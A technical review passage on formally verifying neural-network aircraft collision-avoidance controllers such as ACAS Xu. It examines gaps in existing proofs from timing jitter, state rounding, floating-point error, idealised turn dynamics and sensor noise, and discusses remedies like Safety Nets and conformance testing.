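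Schwarzmann and Lunze give a test that covers every sequence of sampling periods within a chosen limit. They treat jitter as a disturbance to a perfectly regular loop. They compute the most that jitter can disturb the state in one period, relative to the size of the state and the command, and the most that the regular loop can amplify such a disturbance. If the product of these two numbers is below 1, the loop is stable for every sequence, including between the decision points. The test may reject some stable loops. It also applies only to linear controllers, so it can't certify a neural network.

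*Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proves stability for neural controllers that run at irregular times. In one scheme, a monitor compares the current state with the one the network last received, and runs the network again only when the two differ enough. In the other, the software calculates in advance how long it can wait before the next run. For both schemes, the paper computes an ellipsoid of starting states from which the system settles at its target. Longer intervals between the monitor's checks reduce computation but affect the size of the ellipsoid that can be proved. The proof assumes that the timing follows the designer's rule, so it doesn't cover a computation that is late for some other reason. Stability also doesn't rule out a collision on the way to the target.

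*Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) addresses late action more directly by giving neural controllers certificates that don't depend on the length of the delay. But such guarantees are still rare. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, describes combining them with learned controllers as largely unresolved. Recent reachability methods such as Shen and Chou's still assume a fixed control period. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) suggests telling the network how much time has passed since it last ran, so it can adapt its command. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a collision-avoidance proof for a neural controller with jitter.

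A forward analysis could include jitter by letting the length of each period vary, but its sets of possible states would widen quickly. If each ACAS Xu period could last from 0.9 to 1.1 seconds, the relative position of two aircraft closing at 2,400 ft/s would become as much as 480 ft more uncertain at every decision. The uncertainty would stop growing if each decision came within 0.1 seconds of its time on a fixed schedule.

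The continuous-time method could also handle variable control rates, which ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues leave to future work. If the taxiing controller updates its command at irregular moments no more than 10 milliseconds apart, the aircraft moves at most 2.5 cm sideways and turns at most about 0.22 degrees between updates. Under the steering rule, the held command therefore stays within about 0.12 degrees of the continuously updated one. Widening each error band by a similar amount, and enlarging its region slightly, would cover every such pattern of updates, much as some control envelopes cover any delay up to T. The exact amount would depend on the slope of each cell's linear law, and someone would still have to confirm the original bands to complete the proof.

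## What rounding the state proves and what it leaves open

Besides the timing gap, Bak and Tran's proof for fast ownships has another gap because it covers a controller that rounds the state before the network runs, whereas the original networks take the measured state as input without rounding it.

Researchers use "rounding" and "quantisation" for three different things:

- State rounding changes the network's input. The software replaces the measured state with the centre of a grid cell and leaves the network alone.
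- Storing the network in fewer bits changes the network itself. A weight of 0.123, for example, becomes 0.125 in a format with steps of 1/64.
- Floating-point error arises during the calculation, because a computer keeps only a limited number of digits after each addition or multiplication.

Mainstream machine-learning libraries use 32-bit numbers by default, while some specialised chips favour 16-bit or 8-bit formats, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025). Shortening the weights produces a slightly different network, so a proof about the 32-bit version doesn't carry over. *QVIP* (2022) verifies the shortened network directly, using integer linear programming, and *QEBVerif* (2022) bounds the resulting error. State rounding avoids this problem because, as Bak and Tran point out, the numbers inside the network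 stay the same.

### Turning the network into a table

A network that receives only cell centres has a finite list of inputs, and an analyst can run it on all of them. With exact measurements, there are far too many possible inputs to try, so a verifier has to reason about the network's internal layers.

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, proposed adding a rounding layer in front of a trained network. If f is the network and q the rounding, the new controller is

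f_q(x) = f(q(x))

An analyst can check an open-loop property by listing every rounded input that can arise from the region the property covers and running the network once on each. If all the outputs satisfy the property, it holds for every measured input in that region.

The grid of the original ACAS Xu networks isn't public, so Jia and Rinard trained two networks on a modified version of HorizontalCAS. Their grid has 32 distances, 41 bearings, 41 relative headings and four speeds for each aircraft, which makes 860,672 points. The smaller network has five hidden layers of 50 neurons, and one processor core ran it on every point in 0.384 seconds. The larger network has seven layers of 100 neurons and took 0.866 seconds. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the layers, needed 0.6 seconds to check a single property of the smaller network and 171 seconds for the larger one, even with several cores.

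The analyst has to list the right inputs, and it is easy to miss some. The property in this test covers bearings from −0.4 to −0.14 radians. Jia and Rinard ran the network on the 60 grid points inside those limits, which include bearings of −0.157 and −0.314. But the software would round a measured bearing of −0.395 to −0.471, the nearest grid value, giving a point outside the 60. Their own definition of the method includes such points, and a few dozen more runs would have covered them.

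Bak and Tran round the physical state instead of the network's inputs. Their grid uses the relative position in feet, the ownship's heading and both speeds. The program converts each cell centre into a distance and a bearing before it runs the network. Cells with straight edges suit the flat-sided sets that their backward search moves through time.

With cells of 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, the grid for the prototype's full operating range has about 23.5 billion cells, and each of the 45 networks needs an entry for every cell. At the speed of Jia and Rinard's smaller network, one core could fill in the whole table in about five and a half days. Bak and Tran don't need the whole table, because their backward search runs the networks only on the cells it reaches.

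### What changes inside a cell

Rounding to the centre of a cell 250 ft wide shifts the position by up to 125 ft along each axis, or 177 ft from a corner. A sideways shift of 177 ft changes the bearing by about 10 degrees when the aircraft are 1,000 ft apart, but by only about 0.2 degrees at 60,000 ft. Rounding also shifts the heading by up to 0.75 degrees and each speed by up to 25 ft/s.

Rounding errors don't accumulate from second to second, because the model keeps the true position and rounds only the copy given to the network. Rounding changes the flight only if the rounded state and the true state lead to different advisories, which can happen only in a cell that contains a boundary between two advisories.

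However, even one different advisory can matter. A weak turn lasting one second changes the ownship's heading by 1.5 degrees. At 1,100 ft/s, with no further turns, this would move the ownship more than 1,150 ft to the side over the next 40 seconds, over twice the required separation. Later advisories may correct this difference or increase it.

Smaller cells reduce the problem but can't remove it. Halving the cell width in every dimension roughly halves the share of states in cells that contain a boundary where the network switches advisories, but some cells will always contain one.

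Bak and Tran's results show that rounding can change the outcome of an encounter. Before making the cells smaller, they replayed runs at 950 to 1,000 ft/s, and in those runs the rounded controller failed and the original did not. The original could also cause a collision that the rounded controller avoids, and a proof about the rounded controller would then miss it.

### Putting the rounding layer in the aircraft

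If the aircraft's software rounds the state exactly as the analysis does, this objection no longer applies, because the proof covers the controller the aircraft actually uses. The proof still covers only ideal motion and one check a second.

The software would have to match the analysis in detail. For example, Bak and Tran's grid assumes that the intruder flies due east, so the software would have to rotate every measured encounter into that orientation before rounding it. In Jia and Rinard's test, the rounding layer added only about 2 per cent to the running time.

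It is harder to say how much worse the rounded controller would be at avoiding collisions. Bak and Tran write that rounding usually makes a controller perform slightly worse, but they don't measure the loss for ACAS Xu. Jia and Rinard rely on earlier simulations in which a controller gave effective advice by using the nearest entry of the lookup table. Their grid contains every point of the table, so at those points their rounded controller gives the same advice as the original network. Bak and Tran's cell centres don't follow the table's grid, so the earlier simulations aren't direct evidence about their controller. Repeating Bak and Tran's random simulations with the rounding layer added would measure the loss directly.

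Rounding the state in deployment also means that the network's scores no longer change continuously as the encounter changes, a property designers may want to keep. A measurement error of a few feet near the edge of a cell can move the network's input by 250 ft.

The rounding may also exist only in the analysis. Bak's project on the method, for example, describes it as a way to approximate the network. In that case, the original networks still need their own proof.

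### Allowing every advisory in a cell

An analyst can cover the original networks by letting the model use any advisory that a network might give anywhere in a cell. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for HorizontalCAS in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. For each cell and network, they used ReluVal to check whether each advisory could have the best score anywhere in the cell. The model could use every advisory that ReluVal couldn't rule out.

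The analysis then starts from the cells where an encounter can begin. It follows every advisory on a cell's list for one second and marks every cell the aircraft could be in afterwards. It repeats this until it marks a collision cell or the set of reachable cells stops changing. The advisory the network gives is always on the list, so a proof of the model's safety also covers the original networks.

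Most of the computing time goes into building the lists. The grid had 74.1 million cells, which meant 14.8 billion queries across 40 networks and five advisories. These took 227 hours of processor time, or about 55 microseconds each. Running a network at one point is much faster than bounding its output over a whole cell. Jia and Rinard's smaller network took less than half a microsecond to run on one input, although on a different machine.

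| | Julian and Kochenderfer | Bak and Tran at the same speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | HorizontalCAS, 25 neurons per layer | ACAS Xu, 50 neurons per layer |
| Test in each cell | which advisories are possible anywhere? | which advisory does the centre give? |
| Number of cases | 74.1 million cells | 38,400 unsafe cells, traced backwards |
| Time | 227 processor-hours | 60.6 seconds on 128 virtual processors |
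| Proof covers the unrounded networks | yes | no |

Part of the difference in time comes from searching backwards, which visits only states that might lead to a collision. The 60.6 seconds therefore don't measure the time saved by rounding alone.

The lists depend only on the networks, so an analyst can reuse them with a different model of the aircraft's motion. The analyst has to rebuild them if the networks change or might receive wrong measurements. Julian and Kochenderfer tried to allow for errors of up to 5 per cent in the intruder's position by enlarging each cell before querying ReluVal. The queries took about a hundred times as long, and the proof failed. Many of the enlarged cells had both "strong left" and "strong right" on their lists, whatever the previous advisory, so the model could switch back and forth between them until the aircraft collided.

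A network might really switch like this if measurement errors kept pushing its input across the boundary. But the model also allows the switching when no realistic sequence of errors would cause it. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals more heavily, which would change the controller as well as help the proof. The proof also failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed, even without measurement errors, because the model allowed the intruder to get closer than it really could.

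The same idea would work for Bak and Tran's backward search, which discards a cell if its centre gives the wrong advisory. A sound version for the original networks would discard the cell only after a verifier had proved that no point in it gives the right advisory.

For ownships at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, the grid has about 4.3 billion cells. Checking all of them for 45 networks and five advisories would take about 960 billion queries. At 55 microseconds each, that is nearly 15,000 hours of processor time, or about five days on Bak and Tran's 128 processors. The ACAS Xu networks are larger and their cells include ranges of speed, so each query would probably take longer, but the search would have to check only a fraction of the cells.

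Computing time may therefore be manageable. The bigger risk is that the search keeps so many extra cells that it reaches a permitted start through a run no real aircraft could fly. Smaller cells would remove some of these false runs but require more queries.

### Safety Nets

Another approach makes the network agree with the lookup table it was meant to replace. In an August 2026 study, Christensen and colleagues combine a network with a second, smaller table that corrects the network's mistakes. They call the combination a Safety Net and build one each for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS.

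After training, they run each network at every grid point of the original table and compare its advisory with the table's. Wherever the two differ, the correction table stores the original advisory. During flight, the software rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point. If the correction table has an entry for that point, the software uses the stored advisory. Otherwise it runs the network.

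The 40 HorizontalCAS networks agree with the original table at 99.65 per cent of the grid points on average, and the nine VerticalCAS networks at 97.77 per cent. This leaves about 7,500 corrections out of 2.2 million points for HorizontalCAS and about 810,000 out of 36.5 million for VerticalCAS. Including the networks, HorizontalCAS takes up about 5 MB and VerticalCAS about 234 MB, so either would fit into the 512 MB of a current flight management computer.

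A worse network needs a larger correction table, but the combined system still matches the original at every grid point. Christensen and colleagues argue that this helps with certification, because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to show how well a trained model generalises. With a Safety Net, the developer can check every input the network will ever receive.

The sizes apply only to these simplified systems. HorizontalCAS, for example, gives each aircraft one fixed speed. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid for the standardised ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points per subsystem, compared with 53,792 here.

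### Between the grid points

Matching the table at every grid point does not limit what the network does between those points. The network could match the table at bearings of 9 and 18 degrees and still give a dangerous advisory at 13. The Safety Net, like a deployed rounding layer, avoids this problem because it never runs the network between grid points.

But the rounding in this design is coarse. The grid has 41 bearings, one every 9 degrees, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 20,000 ft, that is equivalent to moving the intruder almost 1,600 ft sideways, about nine times the largest shift in Bak and Tran's 250 ft cells. Rounding can also change the relative heading by up to 4.5 degrees.

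The Safety Net also behaves differently from the original table-based design between grid points, because the original design interpolates the scores. Suppose the scores at two neighbouring grid points are as follows, and the highest score wins:

| | Strong left | Clear of conflict | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid point A | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Grid point B | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Halfway, interpolated | 5 | 7 | 5 |

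Halfway between the points, the interpolating design chooses "clear of conflict", which isn't the best advisory at either point. A Safety Net would turn strongly one way or the other, depending on which point is nearer. Two controllers can therefore agree at every grid point and still fly differently, though the example doesn't show which behaviour is safer.

Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier version, from 2021, that covered the states between grid points. It divided the state space into boxes and used verification tools to check that the network's advisories were consistent with the table throughout each box. If the tools couldn't confirm this, the box went into the correction table. Julian and Kochenderfer's cell method is similar, but its goal is collision avoidance rather than agreement with the table. The 2021 version covered 304,000 boxes for a single pair of speeds, and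 only states in which the aircraft had already lost vertical separation (τ = 0). Christensen and colleagues leave it to later work to extend their own guarantee to the states between grid points.

### Agreement with an unsafe table

Christensen and colleagues define the table's answers as correct, so even perfect agreement shows only that the Safety Net is as good as the table. If the table turns the ownship into the intruder's path, a Safety Net that agrees with it perfectly will do the same.

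The table itself may not be safe. Its designers minimised an expected cost that penalised unnecessary alerts as well as collisions, so the table can allow a collision if it is unlikely enough. Julian and Kochenderfer use this to explain why a proof needs tighter limits on the aircraft's motion than the table's own model does. To make the system tolerate less exact turns, they lowered the penalty for alerts, computed a new table and retrained the networks on it. The original weakness was therefore at least partly in the table.

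Advisories can also be tested without treating any table as correct. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) worked out regions in which each advisory is safe to give. They then used Reluplex to search for inputs where a network gives an advisory outside its safe region, and found thousands of them. An analyst could run the same test on a lookup table or a Safety Net.

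A closed-loop proof might be easier for a Safety Net than for the networks alone. Each rounded state has exactly one advisory, so an analysis could look up the advisory instead of bounding a network over a cell, which would avoid the 14.8 billion queries. The shape of the cells would cause some difficulty, because the HorizontalCAS grid uses distances and bearings. Julian and Kochenderfer found that bounding the aircraft's motion in those coordinates gave loose results, so they retrained their networks to use x and y positions.

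### Errors in the arithmetic

Most verifiers analyse a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but an aircraft's computer rounds after each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1 and the computer rounds it to 2²⁴. If the computer subtracts first, the result is 1. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, both orders give 1.

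A neuron adds up many products, so its output depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order varies with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch. On parallel hardware, it can also change between runs.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output and still fail to bound the output of the deployed network. The paper studies interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. These bounds contain the deployed output if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the deployed network, but if the order may differ, the deployed result falls outside the bounds for some sums.

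Using exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve this, because the result would still describe a network that no computer runs. Covering every order of operations is also difficult. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard, which would mean that no fast general method is known for it. They know of no verifier that is sound when the order can vary, and expect a practical one to need strong assumptions about the hardware. Fixing the order would help, and so might fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error is easier to bound.

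For ACAS Xu, such errors can change the advisory only where the two best scores are almost equal. In an ordinary network these regions are extremely thin. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studied three image classifiers and a certifier that is correct for real arithmetic. The certifier can guarantee that no change to an image up to a given size alters the network's answer. Murray found guarantees that failed for the 32-bit network, but only for changes of between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the sizes people normally test, from 0.141 to 0.3, Murray searched the test images and found no failures.

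The errors can be much larger. Murray also altered the networks so that large internal values cancelled each other out. This increased one network's rounding errors about a million times but reduced its accuracy only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. Some of the certifier's guarantees at the normal sizes were then false. A proof in real arithmetic can't show the difference between such a network and an ordinary one.

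Murray's solution is to require a larger gap between the scores. Let L be a bound on how fast the gap between the best score and another score can change, ε the largest change to the input, and D a bound on the total floating-point error. The network's answer is safe from change if the gap is larger than

Lε + D

The check takes milliseconds per input. If ε is the distance from the centre of a cell to its farthest corner, measured in the network's inputs, passing the check would show that the whole cell has one advisory. The check would fail near the boundaries between advisories, where an analyst would still have to allow for more than one.

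Verifying the program code directly would also take the arithmetic into account, but existing tools aren't ready for this. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers, using their settings from a 2024 competition, on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent and a wrong one on 3 per cent. They couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

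State rounding produces a finite list of inputs, so the analyst can run them all on the same hardware and software that will fly. Jia and Rinard point out that the results are then exact, because the proof and the aircraft use the same arithmetic. A proof computed on a server, like Bak and Tran's, isn't automatically exact in this way, because the aircraft's computer could add the products in a different order and choose another advisory at a cell centre where two scores nearly tie.

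The same applies to a Safety Net, whose correction table lists the mistakes the network made on the developers' workstation. Repeating the comparison on the aircraft's computer would find any new mistakes. At the workstation's speed, this would take less than a minute for HorizontalCAS and about half an hour for VerticalCAS. If the order of operations can change from run to run, however, one run per grid point is not enough. The analyst would also have to bound the error and, wherever two scores are closer than that bound, allow both advisories in the closed-loop proof.

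## Instant turns and other idealised motion

Even a proof that covered every instant and used unrounded inputs would apply only to aircraft that move according to its equations. In Bak and Tran's model, the ownship's turn rate jumps to its new value at the moment of the command. If the advisory changes from strong right to strong left, the aircraft switches instantly from turning right at 3 degrees per second to turning left at the same rate. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* bounds the aircraft's motion at every instant between decisions, but it also assumes that the turn rate changes instantly.

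A real aircraft has to roll before it turns. The model leaves out the time this takes, along with any delay from a remote pilot or a radio link. It also leaves out turns that are slightly too fast or too slow, changes of speed, errors in the measured positions and manoeuvres by the intruder.

### The size of the error

In a level turn, the lift from the tilted wings has to carry the aircraft's weight and also pull it sideways. At speed v and turn rate ω, in radians per second, the bank angle φ satisfies

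tan φ = vω/g

where g is 32.2 ft/s². The wings then have to produce 1/cos φ times the lift of straight flight.

| Speed | Bank in a weak turn | Bank in a strong turn | Load in a strong turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ft/s | 9° | 18° | 1.05 g |
| 600 ft/s | 26° | 44° | 1.4 g |
| 1,000 ft/s | 39° | 58° | 1.9 g |
| 1,200 ft/s | 44° | 63° | 2.2 g |

The instant turn is therefore least realistic for fast aircraft, and Bak and Tran's proof succeeded only for ownships flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. Nearly all of that range is above 1,013 ft/s, the highest speed in the standardised ACAS Xu, and part of it is above the speed of sound at sea level, about 1,116 ft/s.

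Suppose an aircraft flying at 1,200 ft/s rolls at 20 degrees per second. It takes 3.1 seconds to reach a bank of 63 degrees, during which its heading changes by 3.5 degrees, compared with 9.4 degrees in the model, where turns are instant. Its heading is then two seconds behind the model's. At 200 ft/s, the same roll rate produces a lag of just under half a second. When the aircraft reverses from a strong left turn to a strong right one at 1,200 ft/s, the lag is about 6.3 seconds, because the aircraft keeps turning left until its wings are level.

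A late command has a similar effect. At 1,200 ft/s, a strong turn follows a circle of radius v/ω = 1,200/0.05236 ≈ 22,920 ft. Ten seconds after the command, the modelled aircraft has turned through 30 degrees and moved sideways by

22,920 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 3,070 ft

An aircraft that responds one second late has turned through only 27 degrees and moved sideways by

22,920 × (1 − cos 27°) ≈ 2,500 ft

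The difference is about 570 ft, more than the 500 ft radius of the danger circle.

The next table gives the same kind of calculation for the other effects. The first four rows are for an ownship in a strong turn, and the last two are for an aircraft modelled as flying straight at constant speed.

| Difference from the model | Position error after 10 s at 200 ft/s | Position error after 10 s at 1,200 ft/s |
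|---|---|---|
| Rolls into the turn at 20° per second | 45 ft | 1,060 ft |
| Responds 1 s late | 95 ft | 570 ft |
| Responds 0.25 s late | 25 ft | 150 ft |
| Turns at 2.8° per second instead of 3° | 33 ft | 196 ft |
| Intruder turns at 1° per second | 174 ft | 1,045 ft |
| Speed changes by 5 ft/s each second | 250 ft | 250 ft |

These distances don't measure how much closer the two aircraft would come. The controller reads the actual position every second, so it can make up for a slow start by turning for longer. But it may not have time in the last few seconds, and the new position may lead to a worse advisory. The proof covers neither case, because the real aircraft passes through states that the modelled one never enters.

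### Collisions under perfect conditions

Bak and Tran defend their ideal conditions by arguing that a collision under them can't be due to noise or a slow pilot, so the advisories must be at fault.

This argument supports a conclusion about the controller but not about what a real aircraft would do from the same start, because perfect conditions do not always make a collision easier to avoid. The collision where the ownship turned back into the intruder's path would not have happened if the ownship had ignored every advisory, so an aircraft that was slow to respond might have been safer there than one that obeyed perfectly.

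The word "fault" is also open to question, because the lookup table's designers never tried to prevent every collision. A rare collision under ideal conditions is compatible with their aim, but it refutes the stronger claim that the system is safe in every encounter.

The assumption of instant turns casts more doubt on the proof than on most of the collisions. In three of the four collisions that Bak and Tran describe in detail, the ownship flies at 111 to 140 ft/s, where even a strong turn needs a bank of no more than 13 degrees. At 140 ft/s, rolling into a weak turn at 20 degrees per second delays the turn by about 0.16 seconds, which moves the ownship by at most 23 ft. In the "immediate turn" collision, the aircraft end up 309 ft apart, so a shift of this size would not prevent the collision unless it also changed later advisories. In the fourth collision, the ownship flies at 964 ft/s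 and the aircraft are only 1.5 ft inside the limit, so a small lag could be enough to avoid the collision.

### The 2023 benchmark

Sheikhi and Bak proposed verification problems that include imperfections such as strong turns of 2.8 to 3.2 degrees per second and delays of up to a quarter of a second. In harder versions, the intruder can choose a new turn every second, or the aircraft can change speed by up to 5 ft/s each second.

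The benchmark's simulated F-16 has 16 state variables, which describe its position, velocity, rotation and engine lag, along with the internal memory of its low-level controllers. To make it turn, the software commands a bank angle that Sheikhi and Bak found by experiment to give the right turn rate. The aircraft therefore has to roll first, and its speed can vary slightly during the turn.

Sheikhi and Bak simulated only the simple model, with exact turns, perfect sensors and no delay. They report no results for the F-16 or for the versions with noise. Most of the known collisions involve speeds of 111 to 140 ft/s (66 to 83 knots), which are too slow for an F-16 to stay in the air, so replaying them requires a model of a slow unmanned aircraft.

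The column headings give the benchmark's collision rates in per cent, but the caption describes them as collisions per million simulations. They are almost certainly percentages. In the hardest problem, where everything varies, the figure is 0.0008. A million simulations can't contain 0.0008 collisions, but 0.0008 per cent of a million is eight, close to the rate of about 11 per million in Bak and Tran's simulations. One entry, 0.00009, is probably a misprint, because even as a percentage it would mean 0.9 collisions in a million simulations.

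In some of the problems, an intruder in a constant turn is less dangerous than one that flies straight. When Sheikhi and Bak fixed the starting position and the intruder's heading and varied only the speeds, 0.60 per cent of the runs with a straight-flying intruder ended in a collision. The rate fell to 0.19 per cent when the intruder turned weakly left, but rose to 0.99 per cent when it turned strongly right. When they also varied the intruder's heading, every kind of turn raised the rate, from 0.002 per cent for straight flight to between 0.11 and 0.17 per cent. Testing only one starting position and heading can therefore mislead about how much the intruder's turning matters.

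The benchmark still has only two aircraft, and it ends with the avoidance manoeuvre. Romani de Oliveira, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems*, simulated four aircraft that also had to return to their routes. They used ACAS sXu, a table-based relative of ACAS Xu for small drones. In 4.1 per cent of 122,416 traffic configurations, at least two aircraft came within 2,000 ft of each other, the distance the system is meant to keep from larger aircraft. Each aircraft decided for itself how to resume its route, which could set off long chains of manoeuvres. The team found no neural version that could handle more than one intruder at a time.

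### Proving safety for a range of motion

A proof can cover inexact motion if the model is an over-approximation that allows a range of values instead of a single one. For a commanded turn rate u and a tolerance δ, the heading h may then change at any rate in

u − δ ≤ dh/dt ≤ u + δ

The proof must hold however the turn rate varies within this range, even if it changes from one moment to the next.

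Bak and Tran's backward search would be less exact if the turn rate were known only to lie within a range. When the turn rate is known, multiplying by a single matrix undoes one second of flight. With a range, each turn rate needs its own matrix, and the combined result no longer has flat faces. The analyst would have to enclose that result in a larger flat-sided set at every step.

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer increased the tolerance until their proofs failed. For VerticalCAS, whose advisories change the ownship's vertical acceleration, the minimum vertical separation when the aircraft meet was 390 ft with no tolerance, 215 ft with a tolerance of 2 ft/s², 101 ft with 5 ft/s² and 12 ft with 6 ft/s². The required separation is 100 ft, so the proof failed at 6 ft/s², though that failure may be a false alarm.

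The HorizontalCAS proof was more fragile. It succeeded with exact turns and a straight-flying intruder but failed as soon as Julian and Kochenderfer allowed a slightly wider range of turn rates. After they retrained the networks to alert earlier, it succeeded with a tolerance of 0.2 degrees per second. That tolerance covers weak turns of 1.3 to 1.7 degrees per second, the same range as in the 2023 benchmark. It also lets the intruder turn at up to 0.2 degrees per second, a fifth of the rate that the system's lookup table allows for.

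The range for strong turns is centred on 3.5 degrees per second, although the lookup table assumes an average of 3. If 3.5 isn't a misprint, the proof covers strong turns of 3.3 to 3.7 degrees per second and doesn't apply to an aircraft that turns at exactly 3.

A model can represent delay by letting the pilot follow any recent advisory. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed any advisory from the last three seconds, VerticalCAS passed only with an added rule against repeated reversals. But a late pilot may do worse than follow old advice because, as *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) notes, the pilot may already be accelerating in the opposite direction when the advisory arrives. A model that only postpones the new command would miss this.

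The model could cover the roll at 1,200 ft/s by allowing any turn rate between the old and the new one for the first 3.2 seconds. But ten seconds after a strong command from straight flight, the possible positions would be spread over about 1,630 ft sideways, more than three times the radius of the danger circle, and the analysis would probably produce many false alarms. Adding the bank angle φ to the state would keep the spread smaller, because the turn rate would then be g tan φ / v, but the equations would no longer be linear.

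### Errors in the measured state

Sensor errors affect the aircraft through the controller's decisions. If x is the true state and e the error, the controller chooses its action based on x + e, but the aircraft moves from x. The proof has to cover every error up to some limit at every decision. Julian and Kochenderfer tried to do this with 5 per cent position errors, but their proof failed.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, search for the worst errors directly. Let l(x) be the distance from a state to the unsafe set, counted as negative inside it. For each starting state, they compute

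V(x) = the smallest l that any permitted sequence of errors can cause before the time limit

If V(x) is positive, no permitted errors can make a system that starts at x unsafe. The program divides the state space into a grid and works backwards from the time limit. At each grid point, it finds the error that would push the system towards danger fastest. It can find this error exactly for a simple control rule, but for a neural network, a verifier first computes a range that contains every command the network might give, and the program assumes the worst command in that range.

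Lin and colleagues' first test uses the aircraft on the taxiway that Katz, Corso and colleagues studied, with the same steering rule. They based the limits on the camera network's errors on those it made on a set of simulated images. They proved that an aircraft starting on the centre line and pointing straight ahead stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the errors stay within limits that cover 99.68 per cent of those observed. With limits covering 99.7 per cent, the original rule failed, but other steering rules passed.

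The remaining 0.32 per cent matters because the network makes many estimates in one run. If the aircraft used one image a second and the errors were independent, about 6 per cent of 20-second runs would contain at least one error beyond the limits. The proof would not cover those runs, although a single large error would not necessarily send the aircraft off the runway. The errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because the same shadow or worn paint may affect several consecutive images.

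In a second test, a rover drives past obstacles in the dark, and its position error grows by 0.1 m every second. Lin and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations from each grid point with random errors. These missed many of the states that the worst-case analysis found unsafe, because random errors tend to cancel out. For the version with a simple controller stored on a grid, the analysis also produced sequences of errors that led to actual collisions.

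The grid method and NNV, a widely used tool that moves enclosing sets through time, both computed the states from which a neural controller might hit an obstacle. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large as the grid method's after half a second and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 seconds, because NNV puts a new box around the set at each step. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took less than half a minute on a graphics processor.

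The grid method would be harder to use for the full ACAS Xu problem. The rover analysis uses 100 values for each of three state variables and for time, which gives 100 million points. An encounter between two aircraft has three variables if their speeds are fixed and five if they vary. At 100 values each, five variables need 10 billion points before time is added. The method also assumes a controller that acts continuously, whereas ACAS Xu holds each advisory for a second.

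*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats a camera-based estimate as the true value plus an unknown error and uses conformal prediction to set limits on that error. In its basic form, conformal prediction sorts recorded errors by size. With 999 recorded errors, there is at least a 99 per cent probability that the next error will be no larger than the 990th smallest, provided that it arises under the same conditions. The paper's limits vary with the state of the system, so poor estimates in one part of a runway, for example, need not widen the limits everywhere.

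*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) instead includes a learned substitute for the camera in the analysis, as Katz, Corso and colleagues did with their image generator. The analysis bounds the observations the substitute can produce, then the controller's actions, then the next states. The result therefore again covers only observations the substitute can generate.

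### Checking the ranges against recorded motion

A proof with ranges is only useful if the real aircraft stays inside them. Conformance testing checks this by comparing the model with recorded behaviour. The analyst gives the model the same commands as the real machine and computes every behaviour the model allows. If a measurement falls outside the computed set, the ranges are too narrow.

The 2023 benchmark's turn model would probably fail such a test. In the model, an aircraft's heading changes by at least 2.8 × 0.75 = 2.1 degrees in the first second after a strong command from straight flight, even with the longest delay. An aircraft that rolls at 20 degrees per second turns by only 1.6 degrees in that time at 200 ft/s, and by 0.3 degrees at 1,200 ft/s. To cover the aircraft's heading at every moment, the maximum delay would have to be half a second at the lower speed and about two seconds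 at the higher one.

Even then, no single run of the model would match the recording, because the modelled turn still begins at its full rate. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) distinguish two requirements in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*. A model is reachset-conformant if each measurement lies in the set the model could reach at that time. It is trace-conformant if a single run of the model reproduces the whole series of measurements. Reachset conformance is enough to transfer a proof that the system avoids unsafe outputs from the model to the real system. Trace conformance is stricter and also transfers properties about the order of events, such as one event always following another.

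Lützow and colleagues also compute the ranges from the recordings. The analyst supplies the equations of motion and chooses which quantities may vary, such as the starting state, the input and the measurement noise. A linear program then sets the widths of the ranges so that the model's reachable sets are as small as possible but still contain every recorded run. The equations don't have to be exact. In one test, the real pendulum was 5 per cent longer than the modelled one, and the ranges made up for the difference.

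No finite set of recordings proves that the model covers everything. As *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) puts it, conformance can be checked for the given samples "but not be proven in general". Lützow and colleagues instead bound the share of future runs that the model fails to cover. If n is the number of recorded runs and d the number of widths, the model covers at least a share 1 − ε of new runs with a confidence of at least

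1 − Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. The pendulum model has five widths. With 500 recorded runs, it covers at least 95 per cent of new runs, with a confidence above 99.9999 per cent. Covering 98 per cent takes about 1,160 runs.

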